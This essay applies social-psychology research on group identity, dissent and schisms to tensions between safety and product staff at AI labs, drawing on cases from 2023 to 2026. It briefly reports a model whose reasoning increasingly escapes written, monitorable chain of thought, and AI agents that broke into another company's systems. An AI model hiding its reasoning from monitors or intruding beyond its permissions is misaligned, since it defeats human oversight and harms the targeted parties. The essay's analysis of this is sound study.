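The usual explanation is that people want their group to be distinct as well as accepted, and they defend the group when someone seems to be dissolving it. An executive who answers a complaint from the safety team with "we're all responsible for safety here" may want to involve the product managers, but evaluators could easily take this to mean that their expertise is nothing special.

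These results support dual identity, in which staff think of themselves as members of both the team and the company. Gaertner and Dovidio later included it in their model, but with mixed results. In a multi-ethnic American high school, students who saw the different groups as playing on the same team showed less bias. But the bank executives who saw the merged bank as two subgroups within one organisation showed more bias.

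One reason dual identity works better in schools than in mergers may be that a merger is supposed to end the old division, so people take any surviving division as a sign of failure. Nobody expects students to give up their ethnicity when they enrol. A safety team is more like the students, because its job requires it to stay somewhat separate from the teams whose work it examines. Dual identity therefore looks like a better aim for a lab than a single company identity, but the evidence is indirect.

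In Hornsey and Hogg's larger experiment, the subgroups lay entirely within the larger group. The later experiment also included subgroups that extended beyond it, and their members were less sensitive to how the researchers presented the larger group. Many safety researchers belong to a professional community that spans several labs, so messages about company unity may affect them less than they affect a team that exists only inside the company.

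The teams may also disagree about whether people with a dual identity are loyal. Dovidio and colleagues report that majority groups tend to prefer a single common identity, while minority groups prefer a dual one. In one of their experiments, White students at Colgate University watched an interview with a Black student. They expressed the least prejudice towards Black people in general when he described himself primarily as a Colgate student. When he called himself a Black Colgate student, their attitudes were no better than when he mentioned only his race, and tended to be slightly worse.

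A similar misunderstanding could arise wherever product and research staff greatly outnumber safety staff, though race relations are a poor guide to how engineers see evaluators. The majority might hear "I'm a safety person at this company" as standoffish, even if the speaker considers it loyal. Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues also warn in *Included but invisible* that stressing what groups have in common can inhibit efforts to correct inequities between them. In a lab, that emphasis might discourage people whose job is to object.

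### Loyal staff and bad treatment

Staff react both to the other team and to the managers who decide between the teams. If staff judge their standing by how those managers treat them, as Lind and Tyler proposed, that treatment should matter most to staff who value the group.

Huo, Smith, Tyler and Lind (1996), in *Superordinate Identification, Subgroup Identification, and Justice Concerns*, tested this with 221 employees of a public-sector organisation. Each described a dispute with a supervisor of a different ethnicity. The researchers asked how honest, well-meaning and polite the supervisor had been, how favourable the outcome was, and how willingly the employee had accepted the decision. They then estimated how much treatment and outcome each contributed to acceptance:

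| Employees strongly attached to | Weight of treatment | Weight of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Their ethnic group only | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| The organisation only | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.27 |

A weight of 0.55 means that acceptance rises by 0.55 standard deviations when treatment improves by one standard deviation and the outcome stays the same. Suppose a supervisor refuses a request but handles it well, with the outcome one standard deviation below average and the treatment one above. Among employees attached to both groups, predicted acceptance is 0.55 − 0.27 = 0.28, slightly above their average. Among those attached only to their ethnic group, it is 0.11 − 0.71 = −0.60. If the supervisor refuses rudely, so that treatment is also one standard deviation below average, the prediction is −0.82 for both kinds of employee.

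On these figures, people who feel attached to an organisation react less badly to a refusal if it is courteous, but their attachment doesn't help if it is rude. They even react worse to a rude "yes" than to a polite "no". A safety team whose members feel part of the company should therefore take the refusal of a delay fairly well if executives have read the test results and explain their decision. It should react much worse if it learns of the refusal from the launch announcement. People who feel no attachment to the company would mind the refusal in either case.

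Only 29 percent of the people sent the questionnaire returned it, and fair treatment may have produced the attachment instead of the other way round. Huo's later survey, *Procedural Justice and Social Regulation Across Group Boundaries*, suggests that the effect is modest. It covered 1,083 encounters in Oakland and Los Angeles between residents and police or court officials of another ethnicity. Residents who identified strongly with America again gave more weight to treatment and less to the outcome. But accounting for this raised the explained variation in whether residents accepted decisions by only 0.7 percentage points, from 31 percent. Identifying with one's ethnic group made no clear difference to these weights. The two identities were positively correlated, as among the university staff, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.41.

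Huo, Molina and colleagues (2005), in *Leadership and the management of conflicts in diverse groups*, tried to manipulate identity directly. Their students needed 50 points on a word task to enter a lottery, and all got 47. A supervisor of the opposite sex told them so in either a polite or a rude email. When the researchers had earlier stressed both the students' university and their gender, acceptance of the decision averaged 6.63 out of 9 after the polite email and 4.92 after the rude one. When they had stressed only the university, the averages were 6.10 and 5.52, a difference that could be due to chance. An experiment with 78 women gave a similar pattern.

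Huo and colleagues conclude that treatment matters only when an institution recognises both identities. Their data don't establish this, because politeness did not have a reliably larger effect in either experiment when both identities were recognised than when only one was. There are hints in the data that recognition increased the harm from rudeness more than the benefit from politeness. If that is right, a company that publicly celebrates its safety team will do more harm by later dismissing its concerns.

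Brockner, Tyler and Cooper-Schneider (1992) found a stronger form of this danger among employees who had kept their jobs after layoffs, and among citizens who had dealt with the police or courts. The people most committed to the institution beforehand lost the most commitment when they thought its decisions were unfair. Having more commitment to lose would not by itself explain this, because it would also produce a drop after decisions they thought were fair.

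Loyal people also tend to judge the same treatment as fairer than others do, and one bad experience seldom destroys their loyalty. A devoted safety researcher might blame three cancelled meetings with executives on bad scheduling, then conclude after the fourth that the executives never meant to listen, and become angrier than a colleague who had never expected them to.

A shared identity should therefore calm conflict when the teams want incompatible things but both get a proper hearing, and worsen it when loyal staff decide the hearing was a sham. They may again be angry at executives rather than the product team.

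### Competing versions of the company

Both predictions assume that staff agree on what the larger group stands for. In 1999 Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel proposed that they often don't. According to their ingroup projection model, members of a subgroup assume that its typical qualities are those of the larger group. They judge the other subgroup by that standard, so it looks to them like a defective version of the whole rather than a different part of it.

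Researchers can measure this by asking people to rate the larger group and both subgroups on the same traits. Suppose a safety researcher gives the company 6 out of 7 for caution and 4 for speed, the safety team 7 and 3, and the product team 3 and 7. Adding the differences on the two traits puts the safety team 2 points from the company and the product team 6 points from it. A product manager might give both teams the same ratings as the researcher but give the company 4 for caution and 6 for speed, which reverses the distances.

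Sven Waldzus and colleagues found in 2004 that subgroups of motorcyclists, teachers and Germans disagreed about which subgroup was more typical of the whole group. In 2003, Wenzel and colleagues linked a subgroup's claim to be more typical with more negative attitudes towards the other subgroup. These claims were strongest among people who identified with both their subgroup and the larger group. This is a problem for advocates of dual identity, because employees who identify strongly with both their team and the company may be the most convinced that the other team is betraying the company.

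Mary Ann Glynn's 2000 study of the Atlanta Symphony Orchestra, *When Cymbals Become Symbols*, describes a similar dispute inside an organisation that had to be both an artistic body and a solvent business. Musicians emphasised artistic excellence, while administrators and board members emphasised what the orchestra could afford. The disagreement became open during a musicians' strike in 1996. Each side's view of which resources were essential was tied to its idea of what the orchestra was.

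Self-interest could explain much of this. Musicians benefit from a larger and better-paid orchestra, and administrators have to answer for the deficit. Appealing to the orchestra's true nature may have been partly a bargaining tactic. Still, a strike over money is harder to settle when each side thinks the other has forgotten what the institution is for.

Staff at an AI lab can have the same argument whenever its mission includes both safety and progress. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to making advanced AI safe, but also states that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how the technology affects society. A safety researcher who wants to delay a launch and a product manager who wants to keep the date can each quote the charter accurately, but it does not specify how much risk is worth taking to stay ahead.

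If projection adds to the conflict, the teams should quarrel even over decisions that take no chips or time from either, such as whether a company announcement opens with a new feature or with the safety tests. Explanations based on interests would predict little conflict over such decisions. Executives who build company pride through speeches could also make the conflict worse if each team imagines its own version of the company.

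Shared interests outside work, such as a local sports club, avoid the problem because neither the safety team nor the product team can claim to embody them. But few people will accept losing an argument about a dangerous model because of a shared interest like this. In another experiment by Waldzus and colleagues, Germans were less inclined to see their own country as typical of Europe after thinking about Europe's diversity than after thinking about its unity. This suggests that a lab might do better to tell staff that caution and speed are both part of the company and sometimes conflict than to insist that they never do.

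### The letter of November 2023

OpenAI's employees largely united behind Sam Altman after the board dismissed him on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Monday evening, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter telling the directors to reinstate him and resign. The signatories said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. The two leaders of the Superalignment team also took Altman's side. Sutskever signed the letter, although he had voted for the dismissal, and Leike publicly called on the board to resign.

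Self-categorisation theory can explain this. The board had acted against the whole company, so the category "OpenAI staff" fitted the situation better than "safety" or "product". Hundreds of employees posted the same sentence online, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which is close to what Turner meant by the shift from "I" to "we".

The dispute also resembled ingroup projection, with staff and directors both claiming the mission. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". The signatories accused the directors of lacking care for the mission. The directors' view was at least arguable, because the board legally governed a non-profit whose duty was to humanity, but it sounded absurd to people who saw the company and its staff as the means of achieving the mission.

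Money explains the letter equally well. OpenAI was preparing a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. An employee with $2 million of shares to sell had a strong reason to sign even without any loyalty to colleagues or to Altman. Microsoft's offer also made it less risky for employees to threaten to resign.

Employees also faced pressure from colleagues. In December 2023 Business Insider reported that long-serving employees with a lot of money at stake had drafted the letter and begun phoning others late on the Sunday night to urge them to sign. Helen Toner, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman, later said that staff had been led to believe the company would collapse unless he returned. She had an interest in defending her vote, but almost any motive would have led someone who believed this to sign.

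The size of the majority makes it harder to tell these motives apart. Once 600 colleagues have signed, a missing name is conspicuous and signing carries little risk, so the 50th signature is better evidence of an employee's own views than the 700th. The most useful people to interview would be early signatories who owned few shares and employees who owned many shares but refused to sign. Without such interviews, money and pressure seem enough to explain why support was nearly unanimous. Shared identity may explain some of the speed and emotion, and it probably explains why people with so little else in common described themselves in the same words.

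Even if everyone had signed out of loyalty to the company, the letter would be weak evidence of peace between the teams, because the staff had united against the board. The Superalignment team kept losing arguments over chips, and Leike resigned in protest six months after calling for the board to step down. His resignation fits the finding that committed people react most strongly to unfairness, but he may also have thought all along that the board had handled the dismissal badly and that the company was neglecting safety.

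## Dissent, silence, resignation and breakaway

According to the New Yorker, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, when Jan Leike complained that his team was not getting the computing power OpenAI had promised, Mira Murati told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Someone in Leike's position can keep arguing, go quiet, resign alone, or leave with colleagues to start a rival lab. A lab's safety depends partly on which of these its staff choose, since an evaluator who has left or stopped objecting can't warn anyone inside.

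### Who speaks up

In 2008 the psychologist Dominic Packer proposed the normative conflict model, in which people who identify strongly with a group usually follow its norms but are also the most likely to challenge a norm they think harms the group. Weakly identified members who dislike the same norm tend to withdraw, because they have less reason to put effort into fixing the group.

Suppose a lab routinely cuts tests short before launches. An evaluator who feels part of the company, and thinks this practice will ruin it, writes a critical memo and raises the matter again at the next meeting. A colleague who agrees but cares little about the company runs whatever tests fit the schedule and starts looking for another job. A manager could easily think the second evaluator is the more contented one.

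In Packer's experiments, people who identified strongly with a group were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm the group, but not after thinking about how it could harm individuals. *To dissent and protect* reports a similar result for US Republicans who disagreed with their party's usual position. Strong identifiers were more willing than weak ones to voice the disagreement, but only if the party's position made them fear for its future. If labs work the same way, evaluators who are loyal to the company should object more readily to a launch that could disgrace it than to a budget that only inconveniences their team.

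Most tests of the model used informal groups, or groups defined by a shared opinion, where members risk little by objecting. Employees who object can miss out on a promotion. *Loyal rebels?* notes that managers weigh rule-breaking heavily when they judge performance and make personnel decisions.

*Applying the Normative Conflict Model to Organizational Deviance* (Gutworth, 2013), a student research project, applied the model to the workplace. Employees who saw a gap between their workplace's norms and better standards broke rules either to help the organisation or to hurt it, depending on how emotionally committed they were to it. In a lab, a committed evaluator might run an unauthorised test over a weekend, while an uncommitted one might take files home out of spite. The company's security staff might well treat them alike, since both broke the rules.

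Unfair treatment can even make loyal people work harder for a while. *The Other Side of Injustice* reports two experiments in which researchers measured how strongly students identified with their university, then gave them information about how fair its procedures were. Students who identified strongly with the university became more inclined to act on its behalf when they learned that it was unjust. The second experiment measured identification implicitly, without asking students directly, and also looked at spontaneous behaviour, so it is less likely that students were only giving the answers expected of a loyal member.

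This seems to contradict the studies by Brockner and colleagues, in which the most committed people lost the most commitment after unfair decisions. Timing may explain the difference, because the increase in effort was short-term. A loyal researcher might try to repair the company first and give up on it only when that fails. In the meantime, executives who see the researcher working late after a refused request will probably conclude that the refusal did no harm. (Acting on a group's behalf can also mean defending its reputation, so the extra effort is not necessarily dissent.)

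### Less conflict, fewer warnings

Friendly relations between teams can hide a problem as well as solve one. In *The Irony of Harmony*, Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009) put students into two groups and gave one the power to hand out course credits. Before it did so, the groups discussed either what they had in common or how they differed. After discussing what they had in common, members of the weaker group liked the stronger group better, paid less attention to the inequality, and expected a fairer share of the credits. But the stronger group favoured itself just as it did after discussing differences.

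Saguy and colleagues also surveyed Israeli Arabs. Those with more Jewish friends thought better of Jews and saw them as fairer towards Arabs, but were less supportive of social change. The survey can't show that friendship reduced their support, since Arabs who were less eager for change may have made Jewish friends more easily. The experiment is better evidence of causation, but it lasted only one session. People who had seen the credits handed out twice would presumably have stopped expecting fairness.

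Evaluators and product managers at an AI lab might return from a company retreat on excellent terms. The evaluators might then expect two weeks for testing before the next launch, even though nobody has agreed to this, and not ask for the time in writing. As a remedy, Saguy and colleagues propose that groups discuss both what they share and what is unfair between them, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Irony of Harmony*.

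A small change in people's willingness to speak can greatly affect whether anyone gives a warning. Suppose five people notice a dangerous fault before a launch, and each has an independent 40 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. If each person's chance of reporting falls to 15 percent, that chance rises to 0.85⁵, or about 44 percent. In practice, each person may take the others' silence as a sign that the fault is harmless, which makes complete silence even more likely.

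Senior people keep quiet too. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, had misgivings about the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion but did not press them, and later reproached himself "for having kept so silent". Macmillan Learning's *Mitt Romney and the Social Psychology of Dissent* gives this as an example of groupthink and adds that groups respond harshly to members who threaten their identity.

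Teams may also argue less because they have fixed the problems they argued about. A lab could check by counting the concerns staff raise before each launch and how many lead to changes. If teams argue less but staff raise as many concerns as before, relations have probably improved. If staff also raise fewer concerns, either the models have become safer or staff are keeping their concerns to themselves.

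### When a faction leaves

The psychologists Fabio Sani and Stephen Reicher studied what happens when part of a group leaves. According to self-categorisation theory, people who share an identity should expect to agree and should argue until they do, which makes such splits puzzling. Sani and Reicher argue that members can agree they belong to one group while disagreeing about what it is. If one side thinks the other's position changes the group's essence, it can't compromise. Both sides then take their failure to agree as a sign that they have become two groups.

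*When consensus fails* (Sani and Reicher, 1998) examines the 1991 split of the Italian Communist Party. The majority turned it into the Democratic Party of the Left, and opponents founded a separate party to preserve the communist name and symbols. Sani and Reicher interviewed 26 members of the two successor parties. The interviewees' arguments differed, but all of them presented their own faction as true to the old party and the other as a departure from it. Many other former members also stayed out of the majority's new party but founded none of their own, so they are easy to overlook. Chabert (2023), in *Mourning the demise of the Italian Communist Party*, calls them the party's orphans.

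Whether dissenters stay and fight or leave may depend on whether they expect to be heard. In 1992 the Church of England's governing body voted to ordain women as priests. Sani and Reicher (2000), in *Contested identities and schisms in groups*, analysed a video and a booklet from a rally of opponents. The opponents believed that women priests would cut the Church off from the rest of Christianity and alter its doctrine, so that it would no longer really be the Church. Whether they planned to resist from inside or break away depended on whether they thought they would be heard if they stayed.

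*Should we stay or should we go?* (2002), a later survey of 211 Church officials who opposed the change, set out the steps in order. An opponent sees the new norm as changing something central and concludes that it has subverted the Church's identity. The opponent then feels unable to voice dissent, stops seeing the Church as united, and becomes more inclined to leave. The officials' answers fitted this sequence but don't prove the order, because someone who has already decided to leave may then start to see the Church as divided and unwilling to hear dissent.

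Some clergy left over women's ordination. The Church tried to keep the rest with an arrangement called the "two integrities", which *Clergy, capital, and gender inequality* (Fry, 2021) describes as accommodating both supporters and opponents. An AI lab would find this hard to copy, because parishes can differ on whether to have a woman as priest, but a company has to make a single decision about whether to release a model.

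*A Motivational Analysis of Group Schisms* puts more weight on goals than on betrayal. In several of its studies, people more committed to a goal were more supportive of leaving a moderate group for an extreme splinter group. On this explanation, a safety researcher might leave a lab because another employer seems likely to do more about the danger, even if the researcher doesn't feel that anyone has betrayed the lab's identity. If Sani and Reicher are right, a proper hearing should persuade many people to stay, but someone leaving for the sake of the goal would stay only if the company changed what it did.

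Neither explanation does much to account for who leaves with whom. Hart and Van Vugt studied this question in three experiments in *From Fault Line to Group Fission* (2006). In the first, postgraduates imagined sharing a house with five other people, either all postgraduates or two postgraduates and three undergraduates. Some read that the housemates got on well, and others that there had been rows about noise and housework. In the other two experiments, students played a game in groups of six in which each could keep £3 or invest it. If at least four invested, everyone earned a £5 bonus, including those who had kept their money. The researchers made up the game results they gave the students, and also told some students that only two of the other players shared their tastes and opinions.

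Participants said whether they wanted the group to split, and which two people they would take with them:

| | Wanted a split after conflict | Wanted a split without conflict | Chose the two similar people when there were subgroups | Chose the same two when there were none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared house (92 people) | 88.6% | 22.9% | 80.0% | 14.0% |
| First game (104 people) | 51.9% | 9.6% | 84.3% | 7.5% |
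| Second game (46 people) | Not compared | Not compared | 69.6% | 21.7% |

Anyone picking two of the five others at random would choose that pair one time in ten, so subgroups had a very large effect on whom people left with. They made no detectable difference to whether people wanted to leave, even in the second game, where participants could see that all the freeloaders were in the other subgroup. If the same is true of labs, a sharp boundary between safety and product staff won't cause a breakaway, but it will affect who leaves if something else causes one. However, these were groups of strangers or imaginary housemates, and they quarrelled about freeloading rather than principles.

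In the second game, players invested 63 percent of the time before the split and 85 percent afterwards. Founders of a breakaway might similarly find one another easier to work with. But every group split, so the improvement could have come from choosing partners, being in a smaller group or starting again. Hart and Van Vugt cite an estimate that one in five North American firms began as breakaways.

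### How Anthropic began

In OpenAI's early years, executives discussed getting national governments to compete with one another to fund the company, but they dropped the plan after employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, then an employee, told the New Yorker that the risk of losing staff mattered more to Altman than the risk of a war between great powers. Greg Brockman says he was never serious about the plan. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that objections carry more force when the people making them can leave. This case fits his argument, though the threat to quit works only while employees are still at the company.

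The objections that preceded Anthropic's founding were less successful. OpenAI's charter contained a "merge and assist" clause, which said that if another organisation came closer to building human-level AI safely, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. In 2019, when Microsoft was about to invest, Dario Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with keeping this clause at the top, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing that June, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled.

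Amodei says Altman then denied that the provision existed, even after Amodei had read it aloud, until another colleague confirmed it. Altman doesn't remember this. Months later, according to Amodei's notes, Altman told him and his sister Daniela that a senior executive had accused them of plotting a coup. They called in the executive, who denied saying this. Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior". The Amodeis and several colleagues left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic.

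This closely resembles Sani and Reicher's model. Amodei thought OpenAI had given up something essential, but raising this with the person in charge achieved nothing. The group then left together. The 18 months between the discovery and the departure also fit the model, if the group's members stayed as long as they thought they could still change the company from within.

Other explanations fit about as well. The New Yorker's account relies heavily on more than 200 pages of Amodei's notes, which Tech Brew says include the line "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". Distrust of the chief executive alone might have led the group to leave together. Its members may also have seen that they could raise enough money to pursue the same goal elsewhere. The group didn't match a safety team, since it included Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, and researchers who had helped build its largest models.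 Shared opinions and trust probably influenced who left more than departments did.

The clause that Amodei had defended was meant to stop companies racing each other. The breakaway added another company to the race.

### Three resignations in 2026

Two researchers left rival labs in the same week of February 2026. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI with an essay in the New York Times about the company's reported interest in putting advertisements in ChatGPT. People tell the chatbot about their medical fears and relationships, and Hitzig thought an advertising business would create incentives to influence them in ways nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment from Scripps News, though it had earlier said it was exploring sustainable ways to earn revenue. At Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research, published a resignation letter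 that described the world as "in peril" and suggested that it was hard to make sure an organisation's principles guided its actions.

Hitzig compared OpenAI to Facebook and wrote that OpenAI's principles might already be eroding, much as opponents of women priests thought their Church was becoming something else. But one person leaving isn't a schism, and the complaint was about how the company makes money, so conflicting interests are enough to explain it without group identity. Sharma's letter is too general to support one theory over another.

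Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September is harder for the identity account to explain, because he never belonged to a safety team. He was 27 and had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a thread that drew 169 million views within days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). That was 28 times the audience for Leike's resignation. If the conflict were one of safety staff against product staff, we would not expect the most widely read protest to come from someone whose job was to make models more capable.

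Coxon did not complain of unfair treatment either. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals, and he thought its efforts were sincere. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, writes that Coxon considered the safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under rather than fake. In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish, Coxon also contrasted his two employers. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken the dangers to heart, while people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first.

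Anthropic's leaders barely argued. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that "Jacob is correct here", put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which the company would keep building. In paddo's view, this shows that the disagreement was never about the facts. That is mostly right, but people disagree about what the other companies would do if Anthropic stopped, and this matters a great deal. Someone who expects them to carry on can share all of Coxon's fears and still stay at Anthropic.

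The normative conflict model can be made to fit Coxon's case, perhaps too easily. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so he may have identified weakly with the company and withdrawn, as the model predicts. But he withdrew publicly and urged researchers at all the labs to "call for different conditions", which looks more like dissent by someone who identifies strongly with AI researchers as a profession. If anyone can choose the relevant group after the event, the model can fit any outcome. A proper test would measure people's identification with both the company and the profession before anyone resigned.

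Coxon gave up Anthropic shares that would have started to vest two months later, which makes his motives easier to believe. However, he still had a financial interest in the industry through his OpenAI shares.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had been trying to preserve people's ability to read a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. Those notes help staff catch a model that is planning something harmful. OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, could do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and the three wanted the whole industry to agree to go no further in that direction.

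The three researchers seem to have begun much as Packer's model predicts committed members would. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, reports that Balesni helped write a proposal, shared it with colleagues, and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. An admirer quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* wrote that the three also defended the company when they thought outsiders were being unfair to it.

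On 1 September The Information reported on the technique behind Astra, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety non-profit Redwood Research, and asked to see the three researchers' messages to him. Some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. Greenblatt and the three researchers deny leaking anything. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.

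The company gave each of them a different reason, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. It told Korbak the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had invited to investigate how its AI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The company told Balesni that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and told Wang that she had opened an executive's email. She says this was a mistake, and she reported it within minutes.

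OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). They said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They gave no details because the company generally keeps employment matters private. They also agreed that the industry should preserve its ability to monitor models, and promised to bring in more outside assessors.

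Safety researchers often treat people at METR or Redwood as colleagues, while a company's security staff have to treat them as outsiders. The quarrel may therefore have been partly about who counted as "us". But the design of a leading model is very valuable, so a company would investigate a suspected leak regardless of which group anyone identified with. Both explanations would also fit an earlier case. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that in 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on the Superalignment team, over alleged leaks.

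OpenAI's denial gives the remaining staff very little evidence about why the three were fired. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the company fired the three for speaking up. OpenAI would almost certainly deny this whether or not it were true, so the employee should still think the chance is about 40 percent. A finding by an outside reviewer who had seen the evidence would be more useful, because it would depend on what happened.

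Korbak said former colleagues had told the three that they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. This account is second-hand and comes from someone with a grievance, but even a justified dismissal could have this effect if nobody knows what the three did wrong. A cautious employee would avoid anything that might be grounds for dismissal, including conversations that OpenAI says it wants.

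### Signing a letter or leaving

Dissenters can also act together without resigning. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development. Wang later put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10 percent of the staff of the leading labs. That would mean the labs employ roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people and that about nine in ten had not signed, whether out of disagreement, caution or indifference.

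The statement's signatories included Dario Amodei, his co-founder Jared Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. Employees who sign what their bosses have signed are hardly dissenting from their company. The statement united people across teams and rival firms by blaming competitive pressure, which makes it hard for any one company to slow down alone. This explanation is based on interests, which the signatories wanted a government to change.

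An earlier letter was much riskier to sign. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that they made few specific allegations. The accompanying New York Times article contained only one, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and it set up an anonymous hotline. In 2026 the New Yorker described what seems to be the same episode in more detail. An OpenAI employee had asked a board member whether she knew about a "breach" in India, where Microsoft had released an early version without a required safety review. Altman had not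 mentioned it in hours of briefing the board. The lack of detail in 2024 could mean that the signatories had little more to report or that they weren't free to say more.

On 8 October 2026, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The three dismissed researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety committee the same day. If many people follow Bengio's advice, the labs will lose skilled staff and some of the respectability those staff give them. They will also lose the people most likely to object to a dangerous launch.

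The people who remain would then find it harder to object. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people who faced a unanimous group gave its obviously wrong answer about a third of the time, but far less often when one other person gave the right answer. A safety team that loses two of its three outspoken members may therefore also lose the third one's objections. Bengio's advice is sound if objections from inside hardly ever change what a lab does, because little is then lost by following it. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests suggests that such objections sometimes do change what a lab does, at least when test results support them, but nobody outside the labs knows how often.

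### Why public resignations are a biased sample

People who resign in public are not typical of those who leave, let alone of those who stay. Suppose 100 people leave a lab in a year, ten of them over safety. If five of those ten publish their reasons and only one of the other 90 does, then five of the six public statements will be about safety, although safety caused only a tenth of the departures. Journalists add to the imbalance because departures for ordinary personal reasons are not newsworthy.

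Contented staff are nearly invisible as well. Platformer pointed out in 2024 that most OpenAI employees seemed happy with the company's direction and that its jobs were still highly sought after. Even when employees threatened to quit en masse in November 2023, they were supporting Altman.

Some people in important safety jobs move to other roles without public protest. In July 2024, OpenAI removed Aleksander Mądry as head of its Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, without announcing it. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, also left the role quietly. Candela wrote that he had become an intern on a healthcare team after years in which management had taken him away from hands-on work. His move may have had nothing to do with conflict, or he may have been too tactful to mention it. Counting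 only protest letters would leave him out either way.

Public resignations can also understate safety concerns. Confidentiality agreements may most restrict the employees who have seen the worst problems, and employees with the most unvested shares have the most to lose by leaving. If Packer is right, the most loyal critics stay and argue in meetings that outsiders never hear about. Public resignations could therefore exaggerate how many people leave over safety while omitting the most serious reasons for leaving.

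Labs could correct much of this by having an independent interviewer speak to everyone who leaves, from both product and safety teams, and publish the totals. The interviewer would also need to include people who had changed teams, and to promise everyone that nothing they said could affect their shares.

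## How team size changes the predictions

"Team size" can mean several things, since fifty safety staff might be half of a start-up or a tiny fraction of Google. The size of the company may affect whether staff feel they belong to it, and the size of the safety team may affect how attached its members are to one another. The ratio of safety staff to product staff determines how much contact the two groups have.

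### Large companies

Fernández-Salinero and Topa claimed in their university study that working for a large employer makes people more likely to identify with their team, but they surveyed only one employer, so they couldn't test this. Daily contact with teammates doesn't explain why the employer's size should matter, because people in a ten-person team have more contact with each other than with the rest of the company whether it employs 100 people or 10,000.

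A company's size could affect how strongly employees identify with it, because a person can know only so many colleagues. Someone who knows 200 people knows everyone in a company of 200, but only 5 percent of a company of 4,000. Knowing colleagues can't be the full explanation, though, since people identify strongly with countries full of strangers. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to compare employers of different sizes while accounting for the kinds of people each one hires. An AI lab that grows tenfold usually adds salespeople and product managers to a core of researchers, and the new mix of professions could weaken the shared identity even if the larger headcount did not.

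### Why small groups attract loyalty

Brewer's *The Social Self* (1991) proposed that people have two opposing needs, to belong and to be different from others. Neither standing alone nor being in a group that includes nearly everyone meets both needs. The theory, known as optimal distinctiveness, therefore predicts that people identify most with groups that balance the two.

Which group best balances belonging with being different depends on who else is around. At an industry conference, the 3,000 employees of one lab are a small group among many, and "we" can easily mean the lab. In the office everyone works for the lab, so the safety team better meets the need to be different. A team can also be so small that its members feel like oddities rather than an elite, as two evaluators in a company of 2,000 might. A safety department of 500 may be too large, so its members might identify with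 alignment or safeguards instead. The theory doesn't specify the best size in advance, which makes it easy to call any popular group optimally distinctive afterwards.

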